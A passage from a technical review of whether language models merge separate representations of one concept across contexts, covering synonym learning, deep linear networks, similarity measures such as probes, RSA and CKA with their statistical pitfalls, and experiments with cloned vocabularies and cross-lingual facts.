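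To see when that happens, suppose each level has ten features, so that 10 × 8 = 80 different pairs can appear in a given position. Each class leads to that position through three successive choices among eight, which makes 512 routes, or 6.4 per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the number of routes varies from pair to pair by about 1/√6.4, or 40%, and this variation is the signal. A training set with P examples contains about P/800 examples of a given class with a given pair in that position, so chance alone makes the count vary by about 1/√(P/800), which is the noise. The noise equals the signal when P/800 = 6.4, or P = 5,120. It is 125% with 512 examples, about three times the signal, and falls to about 12% with 51,200. The number of features per level cancels out, so it isn't in the formula. The calculation is an approximation for large numbers of classes and synonyms.

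The experiments supported this. Cagnetta and his co-authors swapped synonyms in an input, measured how much the activations changed, and divided that by how much activations differed between two random inputs. This ratio is small only if the representation changes little when synonyms are swapped but still distinguishes different inputs. It fell towards zero at about the training-set size the network needed to learn the task.

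Merging can happen in this model without weight decay or a shortage of neurons. In a simplified network, the researchers showed that the first change to the weights for a pair depends only on how often that pair occurs with each class. Synonyms have the same true frequencies, so with enough data they get nearly the same update and end up with nearly the same representation. All the networks were already so wide that adding neurons didn't improve their accuracy. But depth was essential, as a two-layer network needed a large fraction of all possible inputs. When the researchers removed the link between low-level features and classes, even deep networks stayed close to chance after training on over 90% of the inputs.

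In the artificial world, synonyms are perfectly interchangeable, but in real text "three" and "trois" are not, because the words around "trois" are usually French. Since their statistics only partly match, the network will probably not merge them completely.

Real synonyms also differ in how common they are. By the same arithmetic, a form that is a hundred times rarer than the others needs a training set about a hundred times larger, or roughly 512,000 examples instead of 5,120. Cagnetta and colleagues expect uneven frequencies to produce several thresholds instead of one. That would fit the suggestion that networks have unified representations of common concepts and fractured ones of rare concepts. It also means a larger training set helps with a rare form only if it contains more examples of that form.

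### Learning also splits concepts apart

Consolidation implies that a network starts with separate copies and joins them later. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves the equations for a case where the network instead starts with a shared representation and splits it later. The paper studies deep linear networks, whose layers multiply their inputs by weights but apply no nonlinear function. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to list its properties.

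The training data contain several patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. A number s, the pattern's singular value, measures how strong it is. If the weights start close to zero, the network learns the pattern in a time of about

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε),

where τ sets the unit of time and ε is a small number that describes the starting point. Strong patterns come first. Saxe and his co-authors use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as their example. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one further property of its own. The contrast between animals and plants then has a strength of √3, or about 1.7, and the contrast between canary and salmon has a strength of 1. With ε = 0.01, the network learns to separate animals from plants by about 3.0τ, and canaries from salmon by about 4.6τ. Its representations start out almost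 identical, then divide into broad categories, then into finer ones. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network had shown the same sequence.

Measurements of similarity during training can be misleading. Early on, two contexts may have similar representations only because the network hasn't yet learned to tell inputs apart. In OLMoE, the routes were alike at first, then diverged, then converged again, so comparing two snapshots could show a rise or a fall in similarity depending on when they were taken.

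The same solution also gives a reason to expect a single representation. An item's representation depends only on its place in each pattern, so two items with exactly the same properties get the same representation. If "three" and "trois" were unrelated inputs that called for identical outputs, the network would never form two copies. If their outputs overlapped by half, the pattern they share would have a strength of about 1.2 and the difference between them about 0.7, so the network would learn the shared pattern first and the differences between the languages later.

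How far this applies to language models is uncertain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats deep linear networks as one of several simplified cases that give intuition for how realistic networks learn. But deep linear networks can't learn some tasks, such as modular addition, and they have no skills that build on other skills.

### Arithmetic inside calculus

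Kumar and colleagues' main argument against merging concerns skills that build on other skills. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus problems need some arithmetic, but early in training the model hasn't yet learned good general arithmetic. The quickest way to reduce its error on calculus is therefore to develop crude arithmetic that works only for calculus. Physics and accounting may each get their own version too. By the time the model is good at arithmetic in general, these versions are already in place, and merging them could take a great deal of data or computing power.

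The copies might last because once the calculus version gets almost every calculus example right, very little error remains to push the model towards anything else. The deep linear networks suggest that a model might instead learn the general version first, since a pattern that appears in many contexts is stronger and stronger patterns are learned earlier. But that assumes general arithmetic is as easy to learn as a shortcut, and for a real network the shortcut may be much easier.

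Kumar and his co-authors cite as evidence the ancestry of the Picbreeder skull, in which symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a face and was inherited by the later skull. But the evolved and trained networks differed in much more than the order in which they acquired features, so this evidence is suggestive at best. A cleaner test would train identical models on the same text, with the arithmetic first in one case and mixed throughout in the other, and then check whether an improvement in plain arithmetic carries over to calculus.

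Even if order matters, Kumar and his co-authors doubt that developers could fix the problem by arranging the training data, because there are far too many concepts to put in sequence. They suggest that people have an advantage because children mostly ignore material they aren't ready for, and adults can reorganise what they already know without learning anything new. Current language models have no clear equivalent of either ability, though the cleanup phase in grokking somewhat resembles the second.

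### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms make different predictions for the three kinds of scale. In the table, each column assumes that the other two kinds stay fixed.

| Mechanism | More parameters | More training data | Longer training on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks | Less pressure to merge, as spare room grows | More merging, if the data bring new tasks | No clear effect |
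| More capacity | More merging, given enough data | Needed for the best solution to be worth finding | Helps only if the network has not yet settled |
| Bias towards simple solutions | More merging | More merging, if separate solutions need extra weight for new data | More merging while weight decay continues |
| Grokking | No clear effect | Needed before a rule becomes cheaper than memorising | A late switch to the rule |
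| Recognising synonyms | No effect once the network is large enough | Merging past a threshold, which rare forms reach later | Little effect, since the threshold counts distinct examples |
| Splitting of broad categories | No effect once the network is large enough | Depends on how far the contexts overlap | Finer distinctions, after the shared patterns |
| Room for duplicates | Less merging | More merging, if the data use up the room | No clear effect |
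| Order of learning | No clear effect | More merging only if the data expose errors in the separate versions | Little effect once those errors are small |

The arguments for and against merging conflict most over the effect of adding parameters while keeping the data the same. A bias towards simple solutions would give a larger model fewer copies of each concept, while the extra room for duplicates would give it more. Developers often increase parameters and data together, so if a larger commercial model has fewer copies, the extra data could be the whole reason.

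## How can one tell whether two contexts use the same representation?

To find out whether a model's copies of a concept have merged, researchers run the model on prompts in two contexts and compare its activations. They can make this comparison in several ways, most of which can give a high score to a model that still has two copies.

### Probes that move between contexts

A linear probe turns a list of activations h into a score,

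score = w · h + b,

where w holds one weight for each activation, and w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose w and b so that the score predicts a label, such as the number of objects in the prompt. If they train the probe on both contexts together, its success supports only the readout claim. Training it on one context and testing it on another is more informative. If a network writes its counts of apples and bricks along directions at right angles, a probe trained only on apples will fail on bricks.

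If the probe transfers, the two contexts share at least one direction that carries the number. This supports a limited form of the likeness claim but not the mechanism claim, because a model doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can extract (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024, *A is for Absorption*). A probe can also fail to transfer even when the contexts share a direction. For example, if every brick prompt shifts the activations by the same amount, the probe's answers may all be one too high. Subtracting each context's average activation first removes this problem.

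Probes can also fit noise. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, trained probes to recognise 18 reasoning concepts in forms such as English prose, Python code and mathematical notation. They had about 54 prompts per form, and each prompt gave between 1,600 and 4,096 activations, depending on the model. With so many more weights than prompts, a linear probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. So Yuan and Su used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

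Σ (label − score)² + α Σ w².

The second term penalises large weights. More importantly, each probe was tested on a form it had not trained on, where guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. For a single pair of forms, guessing would get 3 of 54 prompts right on average, but it would get 7 or more right about 3% of the time. A score reported only for the best of 48 layers therefore probably reflects some luck of this kind.

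Two contexts can also seem to share a representation because they contain the same words or numbers, and guarding against noise does not prevent this. Yuan and Su generated all six forms of each problem from one specification, so a problem about the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 can contain those two numbers in English, Python and mathematical notation. A probe could then identify the problem from its numbers. Shared words and numbers can inflate every other measure in this section too. The best protection is to use different problems in the two contexts, so that a French prompt and an English prompt share the concept but no names or numbers.

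### Cosine similarity

The simplest way to test the likeness claim is to measure the angle between two lists of activations, u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| × |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Cosine similarity can make two activations look more alike than they are, because a model's activations often all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 99/101, or 0.98. But if all the model's activations have a first component of about 10, that component carries no information about the prompt. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

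A cosine between the representations of two prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated prompts are. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the attention heads that most affected the answer, and found an average cosine of 0.90 between prompts with the same type of question. A cosine of 0.9 between two antonym prompts of that type would therefore not be evidence of a shared representation of *antonym*. One should subtract the average and compare prompts about the same concept with prompts about different ones. The comparison also tests whether the representation is selective for the concept.

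### Representational similarity analysis, by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes that comparison for every pair of prompts at once. Take four prompts. Two ask for an antonym and two for a plural, and each concept appears once as an open question and once as multiple choice. The researcher first fills in a table of cosines. In one imaginary model, the prompts group by format:

| | Antonym, open | Plural, open | Antonym, choice | Plural, choice |
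|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Plural, open | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Antonym, choice | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Plural, choice | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

In another, they group by concept:

| | Antonym, open | Plural, open | Antonym, choice | Plural, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Plural, open | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Antonym, choice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
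| Plural, choice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

Each table contains six different pairs. The researcher also makes a target table, with a 1 for each pair that shares a concept and a 0 for every other pair. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the two tables, which compares ranks instead of raw values:

ρ = Σ xy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

Here x is how far a pair's similarity ranks above or below the average rank, and y is the same for its target value.

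With six pairs, the average rank is 3.5. The similarities have ranks 1 to 6, so the x values are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and their squares add up to 17.5. In the target, the four zeros tie for ranks 1 to 4 and each get rank 2.5, so y = −1. The two ones tie for ranks 5 and 6 and each get rank 5.5, so y = 2. The squares of the y values add up to 12, so the bottom of the formula is √(17.5 × 12), or about 14.5.

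In the model that groups by concept, the two same-concept pairs have the highest ranks, so their x values are 2.5 and 1.5. The other four x values add up to −4. The top of the formula is 2 × 4 + (−1) × (−4) = 12, and the score is 12/14.5 = 0.83. In the model that groups by format, the same-concept pairs have x values of 0.5 and −0.5. These add up to 0, as do the other four x values, so the score is 0.

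The first model may still have a shared representation of the concept, even though its score is 0. When two of its prompts differ in format, their similarity is 0.4 or 0.3 if they share a concept and 0.2 or 0.1 if they don't. On those four pairs alone, the concept score is 0.89, the highest possible. The full score is low only because format has a larger effect than concept. RSA over all pairs tests whether concept is the main factor organising the activations, which is a stricter requirement than the likeness claim.

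The maximum score also depends on the set of prompts. Even a perfect grouping scores 0.83 in this example, because the target has ties. For a large set in which a proportion p of the pairs share the property, the maximum is roughly √(3p(1 − p)). In Yuan and Su's set of 324 prompts, about 5% of pairs share one of the 18 concepts and 16% share one of the six forms, so the maximum is about 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form. A concept score of 0.2 is about half the maximum, and comparing it directly with a form score would be misleading because the maximums differ.

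Statistical tests of RSA scores need care because the pairs of prompts are not independent. The 324 prompts make 52,326 pairs, but each prompt belongs to 323 of them, so one unusual prompt can shift hundreds of values. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the prompt labels rather than the pairs, recalculating the score after each shuffle, and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. Yuan and Su shuffled the labels 1,000 times and corrected for testing many layers.

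In the example with four prompts, a standard test that treats the six pairs as independent gives a probability of about 4% of scoring 0.83 by chance, which many researchers would call significant. But four prompts can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and one of them gives 0.83, so the true probability is one in three.

Shuffling the prompts individually doesn't control for shared numbers, though. If the six forms of a problem all contain 48 and 18, they will resemble one another, and the shuffle destroys that resemblance along with any effect of the concept. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, warn that grouped samples need shuffles that keep the groups together. Here that would mean giving all six forms of a problem the same new concept label.

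### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. To compare two contexts, a researcher needs the same list of items in both. After subtracting each context's average activation, the researcher calculates K_ij, the dot product (as in w · h above) of the activations for items i and j in one context, and L_ij, the same for the other context. Then

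CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that this measure is the cosine between the two tables of similarities. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating all the activations in one context or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change it.

Because of this, CKA is a poor test of whether one network has one representation. Suppose the network with separate directions for apples and bricks is given one, two and three of each. After subtracting the averages, the apple activations are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the brick activations are (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The two sets vary along perpendicular directions, but the items within each set have the same relations to each other, so K and L are identical and CKA is 1. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about layers, that a high CKA shows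 they preserve similar geometry, not that they are the same. RSA over all four prompts avoids this problem because it directly compares activations from different contexts.

Allowing rotations makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, since their neurons have no common order. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, used three measures that allow progressively more transformations. The first allows reordering the neurons, the second also allows rotations and reflections, and the third allows any linear transformation. Within one network, however, later layers depend on particular directions, so a rotated copy can't simply replace the original. A measure that allows too many transformations can also be useless. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same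 score to any two representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are items.

CKA has another problem that matters especially for questions about scale, which is that wider models score higher by chance. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. With N items and P activations in each context, it simplifies to

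chance CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

With 1,000 items, the chance score is 0.62 for a model with 1,600 activations per layer and 0.80 for one with 4,096, so pure noise would seem to become more unified as the model grew. With 54 items, the scores are 0.97 and 0.99. Real activations tend to vary along fewer directions than random numbers do, which lowers the chance score, but not to zero.

The inflation comes mostly from each item's similarity to itself, which is large in both tables even if they have nothing else in common. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this. Murphy and colleagues used both versions to compare human brain recordings with the activations of image-recognition networks. When they shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched their pictures, the standard score barely changed. The debiased score was close to zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for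 correctly matched data.

Gröger and colleagues developed a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the items in one set many times, find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calculate

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a small model scores 0.75 and a large one 0.85, but the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.80. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.25, so an apparent rise with size becomes a fall. They also found that searching more layers for the best match raises the score by chance, so each shuffle has to repeat the whole search. When they applied these corrections to comparisons between language and vision models, most of the rise in CKA with scale disappeared.

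### Features that split

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to describe a model's activations h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It first calculates how active each feature is, then uses those values to rebuild the activations:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

The function σ sets low values to zero. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. To measure the overlap between two contexts, one can then divide the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If "three apples" activates *three*, *fruit* and *English*, while "trois pommes" activates *three*, *fruit* and *French*, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. A high overlap supports the likeness claim, since each dictionary feature stands for one direction in the model.

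However, a larger dictionary can divide a concept more finely, which is called feature splitting. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that begin with a small "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L", where a smaller dictionary might have one for both. If *three* splits into *three in English* and *three in French*, the overlap in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the model hasn't changed.

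Chanin and colleagues also identified a less obvious fault, feature absorption. One feature seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it was inactive for the word "short". Instead, a feature for "short" was active, and it included a component along the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. So the model was still using the "starts with S" direction for "short", although the dictionary had captured it in a different feature.

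This happens because training penalizes active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1, at right angles. The word "short" activates both, and if the dictionary has a feature for each, their total activity is 2. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the activations equally well with an activity of only √2, or about 1.4. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested on language models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at a time.

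Both faults make a shared representation look fractured. They can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because a larger model given a larger dictionary may show less overlap between contexts due to the dictionary alone. One should therefore try several dictionary sizes for each model and check any missing overlap with a probe.

### Changing the activations

None of these measures shows that a model uses what they find. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run into another. Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that give a few examples of an antonym and then ask for another, and corrupted versions in which the examples no longer make sense, such as "house → cold". The effect of a component is

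effect = P(right answer, with patch) − P(right answer, without patch),

where both probabilities are for the corrupted prompt. If a patch raises the chance of the right answer from 2% to 40%, its effect is 38 percentage points. The researchers then averaged the effects over many prompts.

Suppose a model's internal count from a list of apples is copied into its processing of a list of bricks. If this changes its answer about the bricks, the later parts of the model can use the same code for both. This is the best evidence so far that the two contexts share a mechanism, but it covers only what happens after the count is inserted. Two separate counters that write to a shared direction would pass the test, so researchers would also have to damage the apple counter and see whether the model gets worse at counting bricks.

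Copying a whole layer's activations also brings along the language and format of the source. Researchers can avoid this by patching a subspace, meaning a small set of directions. If the rows of a matrix B are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target).

For example, let the first component of an activation be the number of objects and the second the language. If the target is (4, 2), the source is (3, 9) and B picks out the first component, the result is (3, 2). The number changes from four to three, and the language stays the same.

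Yuan and Su used this method to replace the activations along ten directions with those from the same concept in another form. They measured how many of the model's ten most likely next words or word pieces stayed the same. When the directions were chosen to carry the concept, 90 to 96% stayed the same, compared with 44 to 56% when all the activations were replaced. But replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%, so this score is highest when the patch does nothing.

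Yuan and Su argue that their patch does something, because deleting the ten directions changes the model's output. That shows the directions have some effect, but a high score could still mean that the effect is small, not that the two forms share a representation. Copying in a *different* concept would be more convincing. If the number *three* from an English prompt makes the model answer "trois" to a French prompt about four apples, a patch that does nothing can't explain the result.

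### What would a fair test of scale look like?

A fair test would compare several sizes of one model family, trained on the same data in the same order. Yuan and Su's five models ranged from 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, but only two, both from Qwen 2.5, came from the same developer. The others differed in training data as well as size. Mistral 7B did better than the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B on probes across forms, and Yuan and Su attribute this to training data.

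The test should also include checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. Kapoor and colleagues compared separately trained image-recognition networks and found that nearly all of their eventual similarity appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off. Someone who compared only the finished networks might have attributed that similarity to later training. But if a model sees each text only once, the amount of data and the length of training increase together, so checkpoints can't separate their effects. Separating them requires some models that train repeatedly on a smaller set of text.

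Every model and checkpoint should get the same prompts, with one set used to choose the best layer and another to measure the score. A larger model might seem more unified just because it can do more of the tasks, so it also helps to look separately at the prompts that every model answers correctly. Each score needs its own chance baseline from shuffled data, and an untrained network of the same size would show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the wording of the prompts.

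Finally, testing this requires intervening on the models. If scale merges an apple counter with a brick counter, then in larger models, damaging the part that counts apples should harm the counting of bricks more, and copying a count from one context into the other should change the answer more reliably. If the similarity scores rise with size but these effects don't, the counters have become more alike without merging.

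## Does training find a shared solution when one exists?

A model may be right to keep two natural contexts partly separate, since even "three" and "trois" are not fully interchangeable. Several groups have therefore built contexts that differ only in the symbols used to write them. A model loses nothing by treating such contexts as one, so if it learns them separately, the data don't justify the separation.

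### The same text in eight codes

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language Models Struggle with Compartmentalization*, work with the numbers that a language model actually receives. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for that number. Howe and Wingate take a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and copy it c times. In copy j, token t gets the number

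t + 16,384 × j.

If "apple" is number 500 in copy 0, it is 16,884 in copy 1 and 33,268 in copy 2. Each ordinary training text uses numbers from only one copy. All the embeddings start at random values, so the model initially has no information that 500 and 16,884 are the same word. A model is compartmentalized if it continues to learn each copy separately.

The models came in six sizes, from 1.2 million to 984 million parameters. Each was trained for about a million steps, or about 131 billion tokens, far more than models this small usually get. Each processed only 64 tokens at a time, or a few sentences.

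To measure the cost of the extra codes, Howe and Wingate compare how many steps two models need to reach the same error:

slowdown = steps with c codes / steps with one code.

The slowdown would be close to 1 if the eight codes shared everything, and at least 8 if they shared nothing, because each would then have only an eighth of the data to learn from. For the 41.9-million-parameter model it was 5.0, so the eight-code model learned as much in a million steps as the ordinary one did in 200,000. Learning one code evidently helped a little with learning the others, but far less than it could have.

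Separate codes also have to share a limited number of parameters. Each code adds its own embeddings, but the layers in between stay the same size. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, those layers have 6.3 million parameters, so eight separate versions of English would average fewer than 0.8 million each.

Performance worsened as the number of codes grew, even for the larger models in this range. Models with two codes did worse than the ordinary model at each of the four smallest sizes, and the slowdown of 5.0 comes from the second largest. With one code, the 14.7-million-parameter model ended with a perplexity of about 51, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 51 equally likely tokens each time. With two codes, its perplexity was about 60.

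### Two ways to show that a shared solution exists

Perhaps a network of this size simply can't handle eight codes as well as one. Howe and Wingate rule this out in two ways.

First, they gave every copy of a token the same embedding at the start of training. Models with two or eight codes then learned almost exactly as fast as the ordinary model. They repeated the test with two codes at the four smallest sizes and got the same result.

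Second, they took an ordinary model that had finished its million training steps, duplicated its embeddings and the matching output weights, and trained it for another 20,000 steps on two, four or eight codes. Its error jumped, then returned to the ordinary model's level within about 2,000 steps. The error jumped because the duplicated weights give every code's copy of a token the same probability, so with eight codes the right token gets about an eighth of the probability it should. The model only has to learn to predict tokens in the code it is reading, and it can then use everything it knows about English in the other seven codes too.

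With some parameter settings, extra codes barely hurt performance, and gradient descent stays near those settings if it starts there. But it didn't reach them from a random start, even after a million steps. This shows more directly than the Picbreeder skull that training can miss a shared solution, because the shared and separate solutions here belong to the same kind of network, trained on the same text by the same method.

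One detail of the set-up works against merging, which is that the main runs used no weight decay.

### Three attempts to make the codes merge

Howe and Wingate tried adding translation pairs, in which a passage in one code is followed by the same passage in another. The second half is completely predictable from the first, and the models learned to predict it almost perfectly. With few codes, however, this didn't help them with ordinary text. The penalty for separation fell only when there were many codes and a large enough share of translation pairs. With eight codes, it fell when pairs made up at least half of the training examples.

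A model can translate perfectly between two codes and still learn them separately, because translating these codes takes only a dictionary and a way to find the matching position in the first half. The task doesn't require predicting how an ordinary English sentence continues, so the mechanisms for that can remain separate for each code.

Weight decay strengthened the effect of the pairs. With eight codes, it enlarged the existing improvement. With six, an improvement appeared only when weight decay was strong and pairs made up three-quarters of the examples. With five, weight decay made no difference at any share of pairs. This is roughly what weight decay should do, since merging c codes removes c − 1 redundant mechanisms and so reduces the weight penalty seven times as much with eight codes as with two. But that reduction grows steadily with the number of codes, which doesn't explain why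 the change comes suddenly at six. Howe and Wingate also trained most of their models only once, so the exact threshold rests on single runs. They rely on the regular pattern across many settings rather than on repeated runs.

The third method rewards likeness directly. For 32 passages in two codes, the researchers averaged the activations in a middle layer over each passage and added a contrastive loss,

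loss for passage i = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between passage i in one code and passage j in the other, and τ is 0.1. The loss is small when each passage resembles its own translation much more than it resembles the other 31. If the right pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.1, the fraction is 0.99 and the loss is almost zero. This rewards invariance and selectivity together.

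With six or eight codes, the contrastive loss recovered 83 to 84% of the performance lost to separation. With two codes, it recovered none at the standard setting, which compares each passage with 31 wrong ones. Comparing each passage with 511 wrong ones raised this to about 43%, so a weak version of the method explains part of the failure at two codes. No setting recovered all of the lost performance. Howe and Wingate tested the contrastive loss at only one model size, 14.7 million parameters.

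All three methods work better with more codes, and Howe and Wingate don't claim to know why. The obvious candidate is limited capacity, since eight versions of English are harder to fit into a network than two.

### Equal shares are the worst case

Howe and Wingate gave every code the same share of the data. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, had already found that how the data is divided between codes matters a great deal. They trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books in two codes, which they call cloned languages. They measured token efficiency, which is the number of tokens an ordinary model would need to do as well in a code, divided by the number the two-code model saw in it. Token efficiency is above 1 if the other code helped and below 1 if it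 interfered.

| Codes | Share of the data | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% each | 0.89 in both |
| Two | 90% and 10% | 1.00 in the common code, 2.08 in the rare one |
| Ten | 10% each | About 1.7 |
| Ten | 50% for one, the rest split equally | 1.15 in the main code, about 3.6 in the rare ones |

With equal shares, two separate models would have done better than one model trained on both codes. With a 90/10 split, the model saw only 120 million tokens of the rare code but handled it as well as an ordinary model trained on about 250 million. The average cosine between the two embeddings of the same token was also higher with the 90/10 split, at 0.28 compared with 0.02. For matching texts, the cosine between the weight changes that training would produce rose from 0.07 to 0.53, so training on one code was much more likely to improve the model's performance on the other.

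A plausible explanation is that the model learns the more common code first. By the time it has seen much of the rare code, it already has good machinery for English, and connecting new words to that machinery reduces the error faster than building a second version. When the model learns both codes at the same rate, it has no well-developed machinery from either code to reuse early in training.

The ten-code result fits the idea that limited capacity promotes sharing, and it is closer to Howe and Wingate's result than it looks. A slowdown of 5.0 with eight codes corresponds to a token efficiency of 8/5, or 1.6. Both studies therefore found a little sharing among many codes, even without help. They describe it differently because one compares the model with what full sharing would achieve, and the other compares it with no sharing.

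Schäfer and colleagues also tested scale and found that, with a 90/10 split, the rare code benefited more when the model was larger or trained on more text. With equal shares, more text reduced token efficiency from 0.89 to 0.73 with twice as much and to 0.64 with three times as much. More training text can therefore bring two codes together or lower token efficiency, depending on how the data are divided.

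They then changed only the order. The model saw the codes in a 90/10 ratio for the first half of training and 10/90 for the second, so it saw equal amounts of each overall. After 3.6 billion tokens, its perplexity was 21.5 in the first code and 19.3 in the second, compared with 22.2 in both for a model that saw an even mix throughout. This is some of the best evidence for Kumar and colleagues' claim that the order of learning affects what a network shares. But the codes still had to be mixed to some extent, because when the model saw only the first code and then only the second, it forgot the first almost entirely.

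### Codes that appear side by side

Two codes merge much more readily when they appear in the same sentence. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) also doubled the vocabulary, but chose one of the two forms at random for every token, so sentences mixed both forms. The two embeddings of a token ended up with an average cosine of about 0.8, and higher for common tokens. The model needed about 17% more data than one with a single vocabulary, whereas learning each form separately would have taken twice as much. After further training on tasks written in only one form, the model did equally well on both forms.

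Matching statistics can explain this, as they did for synonyms in the Random Hierarchy Model. If both forms of "apple" appear before both forms of "pie", training pushes the two "apple" embeddings in the same direction. But if each text uses only one code, the first form of "apple" never appears beside the second form of "pie". The two forms of "apple" then share no neighbours, and the model could match them only by comparing the whole pattern of relations in one code with the whole pattern in the other.

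This is a bigger problem for the consolidation hypothesis than it may seem, because forms that should share a representation often appear in separate texts, as French and English mostly do, or Python and Haskell. More text of the same kind provides more examples of both patterns without linking them.

### Facts in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Average error is a blunt measure, since a model can share its grammar between two codes but not its facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested facts directly, in models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They invented 2,048 of them, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and slipped short texts about them into the training data. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in code A, and likewise in code B. The researchers then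 asked multiple-choice questions in code A and fitted

accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of appearances. The score is 100 × β_B/β_A, the value of reading a fact in the other code as a percentage of its value in the same code. In one model trained on English and Arabic, β_A was 0.00049 and β_B was 0.0000031. A thousand appearances in English thus added 49 percentage points to accuracy in English, while a thousand in Arabic added 0.3, for a score of 0.6%.

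Models did no better with two codes for English. The score was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger, both effectively zero because noise can push the score slightly negative. It was still only −0.1% when the model was given exactly the same texts in both codes, apart from the invented facts. The two sets of embeddings had a similar overall structure, but the embeddings of matching tokens did not correspond. The model had learned a separate representation of English for each code.

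Gaber and colleagues next forced matching tokens to share part of their embeddings. The score was only 8.6% when they shared 20%, but 82.7% when they shared 50%. It was 78.6% when matching embeddings started out identical but could then change freely. Howe and Wingate had found that models with copied embeddings performed about as well as an ordinary model. Both results could be true despite the apparent conflict, because facts like these have very little effect on average error, and a model could lose a fifth of this sharing without its error rising noticeably. The shared solution may therefore be less stable than it appears from the error curves.

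The exact percentages depend on the formula's assumption that accuracy rises in a straight line with the number of appearances. But accuracy actually rises quickly over the first few hundred appearances and then levels off. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a curve, which matched the data better, though they trust its estimates of sharing less. The curve gives a score of 45% for copied embeddings, instead of 79%. For two unrelated codes it gives 0.09%, so a thousand appearances in the other code would be worth about one in the same code. By both methods, unrelated codes share almost nothing.

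The 7-billion-parameter run partly addresses the objection that Howe and Wingate's models were too small, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about the largest models. But the run used two equally common codes, the combination that produced the least sharing in the smaller studies. Training a model of that size with ten codes, or with one code far more common than the other, would be more informative.

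### Real languages and formats

Exact copies differ only in their symbols, which makes sharing easier than it is between real contexts. But they can also make sharing harder, because they lack the common names, numerals and word stems that English and French have. When Schäfer and colleagues replaced the second code with French, a 90/10 split still helped the rarer language, but the benefit was smaller and faded with longer training. They found no sign that the representations had become more alike.

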